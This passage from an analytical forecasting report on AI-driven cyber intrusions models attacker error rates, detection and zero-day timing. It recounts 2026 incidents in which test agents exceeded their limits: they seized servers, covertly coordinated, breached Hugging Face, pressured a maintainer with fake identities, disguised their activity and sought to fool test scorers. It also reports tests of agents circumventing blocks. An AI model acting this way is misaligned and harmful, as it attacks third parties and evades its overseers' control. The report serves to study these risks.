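Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues told their attacker to work slowly and blend in with normal traffic. It scanned ports and guessed passwords anyway, and in the military run it triggered 4,157 alerts in 32 minutes. The researchers therefore think their results overestimate how well defenders would detect a quieter attacker. Opus 4.6 dates from February 2026, and the much stronger models released since then may behave differently.

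Long sessions also made the agent noisier. After about eight hours, its history became too long for the model to read at once, so the software replaced older parts with a summary. The summary sometimes left out passwords and notes about the network, and the agent then rescanned machines. Repeated scans waste time on an undefended range, but on a defended one each could also trigger an alert, so the hazard rate would rise as the intrusion went on.

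The two studies also contain a little evidence about crashes. In the first attempt at the undefended enterprise network, workstations crashed and the attacker got only 6 machines, compared with 11 in the second attempt. The paper gives no cause for the crashes. In one military run, an exploit crashed the range's own console, and the researchers recorded a draw. Crashes limited or ended at least 2 of the 30 runs that the studies list on these two networks. This is compatible with a true rate of 2% to 21% per run, and neither study was designed to count crashes.

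Faults in the test can look like errors by the agent. On the practice network with 27 flags, eight of ten runs by an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, ended early with at most one flag because the connection dropped or a tool froze. A forecaster who counted those runs as irrecoverable errors would be attributing faults in the researchers' equipment to the agent.

### The defended tests still to come

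In April 2026, AISI announced that its future ranges would include software that watches individual machines, active monitoring and real-time incident response. It does not seem to have published a score from such a range. None of its post titles up to 26 October mentions one, and Zero Energy had no security team. At the time of its July incident, AISI was comparing seven models in 122 runs on two ranges, one of them new.

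AISI has also used AI models in what it calls a defended cloud environment, a test copy of its own research platform. The models looked for badly configured settings so that staff could fix them, and found several real problems. The exercise did not measure how often an intruder would succeed.

The developers' own reports do not provide results against active defenders. OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra lists six automated cyber benchmarks, none of which is a cyber range. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists four tests of cyber capability, also without a range. For now, a forecaster who wants such results has to rely mainly on two studies of a ten-month-old model.

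### Whether agents recognise actions they cannot undo

An agent could avoid many irrecoverable errors by recognising which actions might cut off its own access, but the AI defenders on the ranges often failed to do this. Four hours into an enterprise run, alias2-mini turned off password sign-in on its own machine before installing the digital key meant to replace the password. It could not get back in, which left the network undefended for the rest of the run. Another alias2-mini defender locked itself out in a similar way in the second study.

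Stronger models made such mistakes too. An Opus 4.6 defender caused five incidents on its own network by hardening it too aggressively. These agents had the administrators' passwords and plenty of information about the network. An intruder has less of both, so it may find it harder to predict which change will cut off its own access.

OpenAI has measured something similar in ordinary office work. It gave its models tasks in email, web browsing, project management and sales software, with ambiguous instructions and confusingly similar files. Every task could be completed safely. The table shows how often the models did something destructive or disrupted a service, first without and then with a policy telling them when to stop and ask the user.

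| | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive action, no policy | 2.4% | 2.4% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Destructive action, with policy | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Service disruption, no policy | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Service disruption, with policy | 0.6% | 0.3% | 1.0% | 0.3% |

GPT-6 Astra did much better than its predecessors, but greater capability may not be the reason, because OpenAI had trained it to be careful with consequential actions. Comparing the three GPT-5.6 models is slightly cleaner. Sol was no less destructive than Luna, although it scores higher on the health benchmarks in the same report. This is weak evidence that capability alone doesn't make an agent more careful.

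The policy eliminated destructive actions even in the older models, which apparently could recognise such actions when told to look for them but had not been checking. It reduced service disruption much less consistently. Perhaps an agent can easily recognise that deleting a folder is destructive, but has more trouble predicting that a request will overload a server. That would be a problem for an AI intruder, since most of the crashes it causes are of the second kind. But all the rates are 1% or lower, and the differences between them may be due to chance.

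An agent that is careful with its user's files may also not be as careful during an intrusion. A model trained to avoid harming its user has reason to protect a victim's gateway only because it needs the gateway itself. But an agent that has learned to check whether an action can be undone before taking it might do so in any setting.

### What an agent learns when alarms are free

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and training strengthens the behaviour that led to success. If alarms and crashes don't affect whether an attempt counts as a success, training does not discourage them. It may even favour noisy methods where they are faster.

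Suppose an agent can either spend ten minutes checking a server and then get past it safely, or try an exploit immediately. Each try takes one minute and has a 40% chance of success, a 50% chance of failing harmlessly and a 10% chance of crashing the server. In training, where a crashed server comes back at once, repeating the exploit always works eventually and takes two and a half minutes on average, so an agent under any time pressure would learn to do it. On a network where a crash is final, the same approach gets past one server only 80% of the time, and past all of ten such servers 11% of the time.

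The attackers in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* stayed noisy despite their instructions, which suggests that a sentence in a prompt may not be enough to override a habit. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol from 94% to 100% in simulated network attacks and from 85% to 100% in finding and exploiting flaws, but only from 51% to 52% in evasion. Irregular's set of short challenges has only 22 tasks in all, so it could have missed a real improvement in evasion. Still, the models improved at the skills that tests usually reward and hardly improved at staying unnoticed.

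Such habits can change quickly, however. In one of OpenAI's tests, a second model blocked an action and told the agent not to try anything similar. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs, mostly by repeating much the same command, while GPT-6 Astra never did. In another test, the agent met a warning or an access restriction in its work environment. Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Training an agent with a penalty for each alarm it sets off might produce a similar change in one generation. The noisiness of today's agents can therefore help forecast how those agents will behave, but it may not hold for later ones.

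### What a test should record

A test would be much more useful for estimating irrecoverable errors if it kept a few more records, most of which are already in the logs.

| Record | What a forecaster can do with it |
|---|---|
| Tries per step, and actions per try | Convert a risk per try or per action into a risk per step |
| Crashes, with their cause and how long the service stayed down | Estimate the part of f that comes from crashes, and leave out faults in the test equipment |
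| Lockouts, and whether the agent had another credential | Separate delays from final errors |
| Alerts, including those from successful actions | Estimate the first links between a noisy action and lost access |
| Time from first alert to eviction | Estimate how likely the intruder is to finish first |

The last record, time to eviction, needs care because many runs will end with the intruder still inside. If such a run ends six hours after the first alert, the time to eviction is at least six hours. Dropping these runs from the average would make the defenders look faster than they are, and would leave no figure for the ten enterprise runs.

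An irrecoverable error should not end the test. Researchers can record when it happened, restore the network from a copy and let the agent continue. The run then shows both whether the agent could do the work and whether it would have kept its access long enough to do it. To separate the effects of hardening and detection, researchers can run the same agent on four versions of one network: with neither, with hardening only, with detection only and with both.

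Ten runs are too few to estimate an agent's rate of final errors precisely. For example, an agent on a 32-step range might have a 70% chance of success (s = 0.7) and a 1% chance of a final error (f = 0.01) on each try. If each run stops at the first final error, ten runs contain about 365 tries and three or four final errors. Four final errors would be compatible with a rate between 0.3% and 2.8% per try, which would put the agent's chance of completing the range between 87% and 29%. A hundred runs would narrow the rate to between about 0.7% and 1.4%, and the chance of completion to between 73% and 53%. A full-length run with Opus 4.6 cost AISI roughly $85 at list prices, so a hundred runs would cost about $8,500. The larger expense would be the security team, which would have to respond to a hundred intrusions without learning to expect them.

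## What happened when AI agents lost access in 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents taking security tests at OpenAI and the AI Security Institute (AISI) attacked real systems until people stopped them. The agents were trying to pass their tests, and outside systems looked like a way to do it. No criminal was directing them. OpenAI, AISI and one of the victims have since published accounts of when alarms went off, how staff responded and when the agents lost access. Forecasters can use these accounts to check estimates that have so far been based on simulated networks and human intruders.

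### The scan and the overloaded server

OpenAI's test, ExploitGym, asks an agent to exploit a particular flaw in a program. According to OpenAI, no model has solved 198 of the 898 tasks, so some may be impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for other ways to pass. They had no direct internet access, but they could download software from an internal package server, and on 26 June some gained administrator rights on it. They also used the server to pass messages to each other, which OpenAI had not intended.

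On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about a scan inside the research network. Staff traced the scan to an ExploitGym run, but the responders on call advised that the run did not have to stop, and the agents lost no access. The first three of the six links between a noisy action and lost access were complete: a machine had recorded the action, a tool had raised an alert and somebody had read it. A scan by a hacking test is easy to dismiss because such tests often involve scanning.

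Late on 4 July, a Saturday and a US public holiday, the agents used the package server so heavily that it became unavailable. An alert followed on 5 July, and this time the responders examined the server itself. They found an account the agents had created and other signs that someone had taken administrator control. They took the server offline the same day and revoked the agents' credentials.

The agents controlled the server for nine days, then lost it by overloading it. As with Triton, an outage harmed the intruders more than an earlier warning had, because engineers have to look at a machine that has stopped working. The overload seems to have been a side effect of many agents using one server. A crash rate per action is a poor measure of this kind of failure, because each request may be harmless by itself while the risk grows with the number of agents sending requests.

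The agents lost control of that server, but the campaign continued. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and by 8 July agents had another way out to the internet. An ordinary intruder would probably take longer to recover from an eviction. OpenAI started the new agents inside its network, whereas an intruder evicted by the pump company would have to break in again from outside, through a newly repaired gateway.

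### Two and a half days at Hugging Face

Agents targeted Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, because they guessed that it might have material related to their tests. On 10 July one agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials exposed on the internet and shared them with the others, so losing any one credential would have mattered little. On Saturday 11 July agents broke into the company's system for processing datasets. Within 13 hours of first running commands there, they had administrator access to several clusters (groups of servers managed together).

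Hugging Face later reconstructed what the agents had done. The daily counts below come from *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT services company noze.

| Date | Recovered actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Setting up a base on another company's servers |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Breaking in and spreading through the clusters |
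| 12 July | 3,892 | Exploring the internal network and source code |
| 13 July, until 14:14 UTC | 1,130 | Copying data, trying to keep access, cleaning up |

Most of the agents' actions failed, according to the extracts from Hugging Face's account in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. The agents changed channels when something blocked them and returned to earlier leads. An agent running GPT-5.6 Sol got into a processing server and requested information about the wider cluster and the cluster's stored passwords. The system denied both requests, but the agent kept the access it already had. Nearly all of the failures must have been recoverable, because the intrusion went on for days.

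The agents also avoided some worse errors. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* reports that every destructive command they sent to Hugging Face's cloud provider was a dry run, which checks whether the provider would allow a command without carrying it out. This may have been caution, but dry runs are also a way to find out what a stolen credential can do. In OpenAI's office tests, models told when to stop and ask avoided destructive actions completely but still sometimes disrupted services. The July agents were similarly uneven, as some overloaded the package server before others sent the dry runs to the cloud provider.

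Losing a single agent mattered less than it would in an ordinary intrusion. In the METR report *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 of them joined the attack. They also found that the group often gave its riskiest experiments to agents that had little of their budget left. An agent that crashed its own environment in such an experiment could not recover, but the rest kept their access and learned from the result.

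Several of Hugging Face's security tools produced signals during the attack, but the company did not raise their priority or connect them in time, according to noze. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says AI-assisted monitoring eventually connected the signals and revealed the intrusion. The disclosure was published on Thursday 16 July and says the company detected the intrusion earlier that week, so Hugging Face probably did not recognise Saturday's break-in until Sunday or Monday. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The weekend may therefore have contributed to the delay.

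On Monday 13 July the security team cut the agents' network access. Hugging Face closed the flaws the agents had used to get in, removed their footholds, revoked their credentials and rebuilt the compromised machines. The combined loss of routes, credentials and footholds ended the attempt, which had continued through thousands of failed actions.

Before they were evicted, the agents had downloaded four private code repositories and accessed five datasets that seem to contain test problems and solutions. Hugging Face believes they wanted to steal the solutions, in which case they had largely succeeded. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. The agents had found no general way to do that by 13 July. They were worried about a check on how they had obtained their answers, but as far as Wijk and colleagues know,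 OpenAI had never put that check in place. If so, further access to Hugging Face would not have helped them.

A forecaster should probably count the intrusion as a success. Most intruders want data or control, and these agents got both.

### How quickly the agents replaced what they lost

Hugging Face concluded that AI agents let an attacker replace failed paths much faster (quoted in Willison, 2026). SC Media's *Why human speed defense has failed* similarly argues that a human attacker could not keep up so many failed attempts for days. The agents averaged more than five actions a minute on 11 July, so they lost a few seconds when an action failed.

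This fits the formula s/(s + f), in which recoverable errors delay the intruder but do not lower its chance of eventual success. It also explains why persistence stopped helping the agents on 13 July. An intruder can replace a failed path only if it still has somewhere to start from. Hugging Face quickly removed all the starting points it could find, and the agents did not get back in.

However, a large share of the agents' runs had already ended by the morning of 12 July, before the eviction. These included the runs of every central coordinator that Wijk and colleagues identified. Many runs stopped at the same moment, and the investigators do not know why. The number of actions had also halved that day before the eviction. Nobody can tell whether the agents would have found another way in if all 700 had still been running with fresh budgets.

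On 19 July, agents at OpenAI running a different internal model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator rights on the package server. An alert that day led to a wider investigation. By the early hours of 20 July, responders had removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created, and they began to rebuild the whole cluster.

A clean rebuild also removes footholds that a search would miss, unless someone restores them from a copy. OpenAI then shut down the internal model that had driven most of the attack, so agents running on it could not try again.

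### The risk per action, calculated backwards

The number of recovered actions invites a simple calculation. If every action carries the same independent risk q of ending the intrusion, the chance of surviving n actions is (1 − q)ⁿ. For an even chance of survival:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.5, so q ≈ 0.693/n

With 17,600 actions, q is about 0.00004, so each action's risk of a final error must be below about 1 in 25,000 for the intrusion to have a better than even chance of surviving them all. The earlier calculations assumed a risk of 1% per action, which makes the chance of surviving 17,600 actions practically zero. Someone might conclude that final errors are hundreds of times rarer than those calculations assumed.

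That conclusion doesn't follow, partly because the risk is that of a whole group of agents losing access. If the 17,600 actions were spread evenly over the 700 attackers, each agent took about 25. An agent with a 1% chance per action of losing its own access would have a 78% chance of keeping it through 25 actions, and the others would carry on if it lost access. The record is therefore compatible with a 1% risk per action for a single agent and a much smaller risk for the group.

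Hugging Face could not see many of the actions either. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it recovered them from the agents' logs on an outside server that the agents used as a base. An action on that server could not set off an alarm at Hugging Face unless it reached the company's systems. Almost 5,000 of the actions also came before the break-in began on 11 July. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, a replay of the incident, gives the exact total as 17,613, in about 6,280 groups of related actions. The table shows how the result changes with the number of actions, or groups of actions, that could have led to eviction.

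| What could have led to eviction | Number | Risk per item for an even chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| Every recovered action | 17,613 | 1 in 25,400 |
| Actions from 11 July onwards | 12,699 | 1 in 18,300 |
| Each group of related actions | 6,280 | 1 in 9,100 |
| One action in ten | 1,761 | 1 in 2,500 |

The one in ten is an illustration, because nobody has published the share that Hugging Face could see.

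The even chance is also an assumption. The group kept its access for a while and then lost it. One eviction in 12,699 actions gives an estimated risk of about 1 in 12,700 per action, but a single event is compatible with a risk anywhere from about 1 in 3,400 to 1 in 500,000.

The actions were also not independent. Suppose there was a 50% chance that nobody would connect the alerts before Monday. The intrusion would then have had a 50% chance of lasting the weekend, whether the agents took 12 actions or 12,000. Dividing the risk among 12,000 actions gives a tiny figure for each, but taking a tenth as many actions would not have cut the risk to a tenth.

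Finally, this incident is well known because the agents got so far. Suppose the true risk were 1 in 5,000 per action. Only about 3% of intrusions would survive 17,600 actions, but only those would leave a log that long to analyse. A forecaster who looked only at them would greatly underestimate the risk. Correcting for this would require a count of similar intrusions that ended after ten or a hundred actions, and no such count exists.

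The incident supports the claim that an intruder can fail at most of what it tries and still succeed, provided that errors that end the intrusion are rare enough. If 1% of actions got the agents past a step and 1 in 12,700 led to eviction, they would pass each step 99.2% of the time and all 32 steps of a network like "The Last Ones" 78% of the time. The 1% is an assumption.

### The halted runs at AISI

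AISI's agents had permission to use the internet, so they could reach real people without breaking out of anything. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project. It created false identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code, but the maintainer refused.

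The agent lost a route and some of its secrecy because of the refusal, but it still had options. When someone publicly challenged the contribution, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The wider effort could also continue after a run ended. One agent left instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them.

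The agents lost all access on 28 July, after AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. The team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert it had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines. This response was far faster than the 24-hour average in the earlier race calculation. But the agents had been active for up to three days before the alert, so their chance of finishing depended much more on when the alert came than on how quickly the team responded.

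The figure of 10 runs out of 122 is not an intrusion success rate, because the most serious attempts failed and the agents in the other 112 runs stayed within the test. It is not a rate of irrecoverable errors either, because AISI stopped every run that was still going, whether or not its agent had done anything wrong.

In July 2026, Anthropic also disclosed three cases in which its models reached real systems during security tests. These cases are further evidence that agents can gain access, but they don't show how often agents lose it, because companies have much less reason to report an agent that crashed the first server it reached than one that got in.

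### How long the agents lasted

The published dates allow a rough check on the detection times for human intruders. For each case, the table shows the time from the first known unauthorised action of that phase to the day people ended the agents' access or stopped their runs.

| Case | Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, first control of the package server | 26 June | 5 July | 9 days |
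| OpenAI, activity after the new way out | 8 July | 20 July | 12 days |
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 13 July | 2.5 days |
| AISI's test agents | 25 July | 28 July | 3 days |

In the four cases, agents kept access for an average of 6.6 days. If the chance of removal in each hour is constant, an intruder with that average would complete a 20-hour intrusion 88% of the time and a two-week intrusion 12% of the time. With Mandiant's median of 14 days for human intruders, those figures would be 96% and 50%. All four cases ended sooner than that median, which might mean agents are noisier than people.

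Four cases are too few to estimate the average precisely. It could be anywhere from 3 to 24 days, a range that includes the average of about 20 days implied by Mandiant's median. Across this range, the two-week intrusion's chance of success varies from 1% to 56%. Three of the cases involve the same OpenAI tests, so they aren't independent, and the real uncertainty is wider. AISI's agents never had a foothold in a victim's network, but excluding them raises the estimated average only to 7.8 days.

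Who stopped the agents matters more than the exact average. In three of the four cases, the organisation that ran the agents also stopped them, and it could read their logs and switch them off. A company attacked by a criminal's agents can do neither, so those three cases are not good evidence that an ordinary victim would remove an intruder within two weeks. Only Hugging Face had to evict agents that somebody else was running, and many of them had already stopped by then.

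Three of the four losses of access began with a security alert, and one with an outage. Lockouts seem to have played little part. The agents relied mainly on credentials they had found, and the usual lockout rules target password guessing.

### Agents working for people

Fewer details are available about intrusions in which people directed the agents or built them to attack. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-linked group had used Claude Code, its coding agent, against about 30 targets. Claude sometimes invented credentials, claiming to have obtained logins that did not work.

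An invented credential usually causes a recoverable error. The sign-in fails, and the agent or its operator looks for a real credential. But each failed sign-in leaves a trace and counts towards a lockout, which would also block a real stolen password for the same account. If an agent can't tell real credentials from invented ones, its number of failures therefore understates its risk of an irrecoverable error.

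*Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach* describes how one person used two AI platforms against nine Mexican government targets over about seven weeks. That is much longer than any of the four cases above, but it measures the whole campaign rather than access to any one target. The intruder may have lost access to several targets along the way and moved on to the others.

In July 2026 the security company Sysdig reported what it called the first completely autonomous ransomware attack, according to Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026). For such an attack, a forecaster should count the risk that defenders will evict the agent only until it has encrypted the files.

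Amazon Web Services watched an AI agent attack one of its decoys. *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the agent took 94 actions in 12.7 minutes without a syntax error. The decoy offered planted cloud credentials, which the agent tested within ten seconds.

The agent made almost no mistakes by the usual measures, but its attempt was worthless from the first action because the server was fake. All 94 actions gave Amazon information about how the agent worked. On a real company's network, using a planted credential could have triggered automatic isolation within seconds, well before the 12.7 minutes were up. Amazon chose which case to publish, so this one does not show how often agents fall for decoys.

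## How many attempts and shared losses change the total

After an error ends one attempt, the attacker can try another company the next day. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of success and the attempts are independent. The chance that 50 of them all fail is 0.95⁵⁰, or 8%, so the attacker has a 92% chance of at least one success.

### Any victim or one particular victim

That calculation applies to a criminal who will accept any victim. On 31 August 2026, one operator directed a few hundred AI agents at a print-management program used by schools and offices. Ezra and Zhang (2026), in *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck*, report that the agents wrote exploits for two flaws made public four days earlier and broke into a first real victim in under four hours. The next morning they broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. The security company GreyNoise eventually counted 395 compromised organisations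 in 48 countries. The count excludes failures, so it can't be used to calculate a success rate, but an operator with that many targets can make many irrecoverable errors and still find victims.

An attacker who needs the pump company's designs gains nothing by breaking into a school. An attacker who needs several particular networks is worse off still, because a single failure can defeat the plan. With a 60% chance at each of five networks, the chance of getting into all five is 0.6⁵, or 8%. To have an even chance of getting into all five, the attacker would need an 87% chance at each. If any five out of ten similar networks would do, a 60% chance at each gives an 83% chance of getting into at least five. A forecast about taking control of a power grid therefore depends heavily on whether the attacker needs particular control rooms or just enough of them.

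Attempts can also fail together without anyone discovering anything. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an exploit works on no machine, and that otherwise each attempt has a 10% chance of success. The average success rate is still 5% per attempt, but the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is only about 50%.

### When one failure spoils the other attempts

The attempts in a campaign usually share flaws, tools, stolen passwords and servers, and the discovery of any of these can spoil them all. Let P be the chance that one attempt succeeds, and c the chance that a failed attempt causes such a shared loss. An attempt then succeeds with probability P, causes a shared loss with probability (1 − P)c, or fails and leaves the attacker free to try elsewhere. As with tries at a single step, the result depends on which comes first, the success or the loss. The chance of succeeding before the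 loss is:

P / (P + (1 − P)c)

The table uses P = 5%. Its last column is for an attacker who needs five victims, no matter which.

| c | One success, unlimited attempts | One success, at most 50 attempts | Five successes, unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 92% | 100% |
| 1% | 84% | 80% | 42% |
| 10% | 34% | 34% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 10% | 10% | 0.0008% |

At c = 10%, a longer list of targets barely helps the attacker, because the loss usually comes within the first dozen attempts. The 50% row is probably closest to repeated attempts on a single network, where every failure alerts the same security team. Unlimited retries there raise the attacker's chance of success only from 5% to 10%.

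The formula assumes that the attacker makes one attempt at a time. If all 50 attempts are under way before defenders react, a shared loss comes too late to stop any of them, and the chance is 92% again, whatever c is. With two waves of 25 and c = 10%, the chance is 74%. A forecaster therefore has to compare the pace of the campaign with the time defenders need to spread the news and repair the flaw.

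Repairs are usually slow compared with 26 seconds. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) cites a finding that a flaw has no fix for a median of nine days after someone detects an attack on it. Owners then have to install the fix. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which half of the vulnerable machines were updated after 27 days if the update installed silently, and after 41 days if users had to act. By these figures, an attacker would still find about half of its targets vulnerable five weeks after the attack was detected.

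The formula also leaves out discoveries that follow a success. The July agents kept stolen credentials and attack files in one account on an outside storage service. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the files it preserved from that account, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face's investigators had also come across the account, which helped the two companies work out that they were investigating the same intruders. Sharing had also helped the agents get in, so shared tools tend to raise both P and c.

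Spare tools limit the damage, as a second flaw in the package server did for the July agents. An attacker with three independent sets of tools, each with the 34% chance of success from the table, has a 72% chance that at least one will succeed.

### Using a secret flaw now or saving it

A flaw for which the software's maker has released no fix is called a zero-day. An attacker who knows of one may lose it by using it, because the victim may notice, or by waiting, because somebody else may find and report it. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, model when to use what they call a resource, meaning any way of exploiting a weakness in a target's system. Their model has five terms:

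- The stakes are what the attacker would gain by using the resource this year. The attacker knows the current stakes, but only the odds of various stakes in later years.
- Stealth is the chance that the resource will still work next year if the attacker uses it now.
- Persistence is the chance that it will still work next year if the attacker does not use it now.
- The threshold is the lowest stakes at which the attacker will use it.
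- The discount rate, w, is what a gain next year is worth compared with the same gain today, typically 0.9.

Let u be the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given year, and g the average gain when they do. The resource's value, V, is then:

V = u × g / (1 − w × persistence + u × w × (persistence − stealth))

In the paper's worked case, a die roll sets each year's stakes, from 1 to 6, and stealth is half of persistence. With a persistence of 0.8 and a stealth of 0.4, an attacker who waits for stakes of at least 3 uses the resource in four years out of six, for an average gain of 4.5 per use. The value is 3/0.52, or 5.77. The table compares the other thresholds, with the best value for each persistence in bold.

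| Threshold | Persistence 0.1 | Persistence 0.8 | Persistence 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (use at once) | **3.66** | 5.47 | 6.36 |
| 2 | 3.52 | 5.75 | 7.02 |
| 3 | 3.19 | **5.77** | 7.50 |
| 4 | 2.68 | 5.43 | **7.69** |
| 5 | 1.98 | 4.58 | 7.33 |
| 6 | 1.09 | 2.94 | 5.71 |

High persistence favours waiting. High stealth favours early use because the attacker will probably be able to use the resource again. Rare but enormous stakes, as in a war, also favour waiting. If the stakes never change, the best policy is to use the resource immediately and keep using it for as long as it works. Axelrod and Iliev give the example of criminals who sell stolen credit card details.

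The more widely an attacker uses the same tools, the more likely they are to be exposed. Suppose each attempt has a P = 5% chance of success, and only failures can expose the tools, each with probability c. After 50 attempts, the chance that the tools are still unexposed is 62% at c = 1%, but less than 1% at c = 10%. An attacker facing the higher rate has good reason to save its tools for an important target, so years without a detected attack are weak evidence that a rival state is unable to break in.

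The model is more useful for ordering the considerations than for predicting dates. Axelrod and Iliev apply it to Stuxnet, the worm that disabled about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant. Stuxnet relied on four zero-days, so its persistence was probably low, and the stakes were high. Under the model, the best choice was to use it immediately, and the attackers apparently did. But Axelrod and Iliev explain China's everyday espionage by supposing that the Chinese expected either low persistence or high stealth, and with assumptions that flexible, the model could fit almost any timing. They acknowledge that estimating the gains is the hardest part.

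### How long secret flaws used to last

The best historical figures for persistence come from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study by the research organisation RAND of more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. The exploits had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years after discovery. A quarter lasted less than 1.5 years, and another quarter lasted more than 9.5 years. A constant hazard with the same average would put those points at 2.0 and 9.6 years, so it fits fairly well, though it somewhat underestimates how many exploits lasted only a short time.

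Ablon and Bogart also estimated that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7% of the flaws in a stockpile each year. This is lower than the loss of about 13% a year that an average life of 6.9 years would imply at a constant hazard. At 5.7%, each flaw has a persistence of about 0.943 over a year. A tool like Stuxnet that needs four flaws at once would have a persistence of 0.943⁴, or about 0.79.

Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that the dataset is small and possibly unusual. The dataset also counts how often flaws became public rather than how often a rival intelligence service found them and kept them secret. Public disclosure is the more relevant measure for a shared loss, because a rival that keeps a flaw secret does not prompt a repair.

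### What AI-driven discovery has changed

Lbath and colleagues count 89,749 newly published flaws from January to October 2026, compared with 39,638 in the same months of 2025. Where the age of the code is known, severe flaws at least ten years old turned up 6 to 11 times as often as in 2025. Many of these would once have been good candidates for a long-lived stockpile. The records rarely show which tool was used to find a flaw, so nobody can say how much of the increase is due to AI.

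Different people also find the same flaw more often than before. The programmer Willy Tarreau, quoted by Willison (2026), said that the Linux kernel's security list was receiving duplicate reports daily, which "never happened before". In the mailing-list thread *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, the kernel maintainer Greg KH (2026) wrote that duplicates arrived within the few days it takes to merge a fix. In the same thread, Bagnall (2026), who works on the file-sharing software Samba, estimated that the project receives more than one report for maybe a third of its valid security bugs.

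Bagnall's figure of a third isn't comparable to RAND's 5.7%, because it covers only bugs that somebody has reported and isn't a yearly rate. The two figures therefore don't show that secret flaws now become known six times as fast. If all of Samba's flaws were equally easy to find, this many duplicates would mean that people had already found about half of them. More likely, AI tools keep finding the same easy flaws and missing others.

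Tests suggest that different models often find and miss the same flaws. In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) gave ten inexpensive models the files containing 95 flaws that their company's AI system had already found. The best model rediscovered 65 in four passes. With some background on the code, all ten models found the same 21 flaws and missed the same 11, nine of which were in C code. *PROBE* (2026) shows a similar pattern for software bugs. If GPT-5.6 Luna found a bug in all nine of its runs, another model found it 87% of the time, compared with 5% for bugs that Luna never found.

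An average persistence rate can therefore mislead. Suppose AI tools easily find half of an attacker's secret flaws, so that 80% of those are lost each year, while the other half are still lost at 5.7% a year. The stockpile shrinks by 43% in the first year. After three years 42% of it would be left, nearly all flaws that the tools miss, whereas a constant 43% annual loss would leave only 19%. An attacker who finds flaws with a widely available model will probably hold mostly flaws that others will soon find.

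Flaws are also harder to keep secret. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer who knew roughly what a flaw was about and whose agents then found an exploit before the public fix. A single leak can thus let many attackers exploit a secret flaw, and their attacks make defenders more likely to discover it.

Policy experts expect this to affect states. *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes a possible shortage for government hackers. *After the Flood* (Daniel, 2026) argues that the United States must change how it decides which flaws to keep for its own operations.

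The evidence so far doesn't show that attackers are running short of flaws to exploit. Mosk studied Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected American companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview. The number of flaws these companies disclosed more than doubled relative to Chinese technology companies without access. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%, but the number of exploited flaws did not change. If defenders disclose many more flaws and attackers exploit as many as before, the share falls without attackers losing anything.

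The companies may mostly have found flaws that attackers didn't have, or attackers may have lost some and either replaced them or hurried to use the rest. Axelrod and Iliev's model predicts such a rush, because more effort to find flaws lowers persistence, which in turn lowers the threshold for use. But the predicted change is modest. In the die example, cutting persistence from 0.94 to 0.67 lowers the best threshold from 3 to 2 and the resource's value by about a quarter.

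The supply of flaws is also not fixed. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models a pool of flaws that new code and configuration changes keep refilling. Finders discover a certain fraction of the pool in each period. If they double that fraction and nothing else changes, the pool eventually shrinks by half and stays there. Each flaw lasts a shorter time, but an attacker can still find new ones. Lbath and colleagues saw no sign that flaws were running out in the code they could date.

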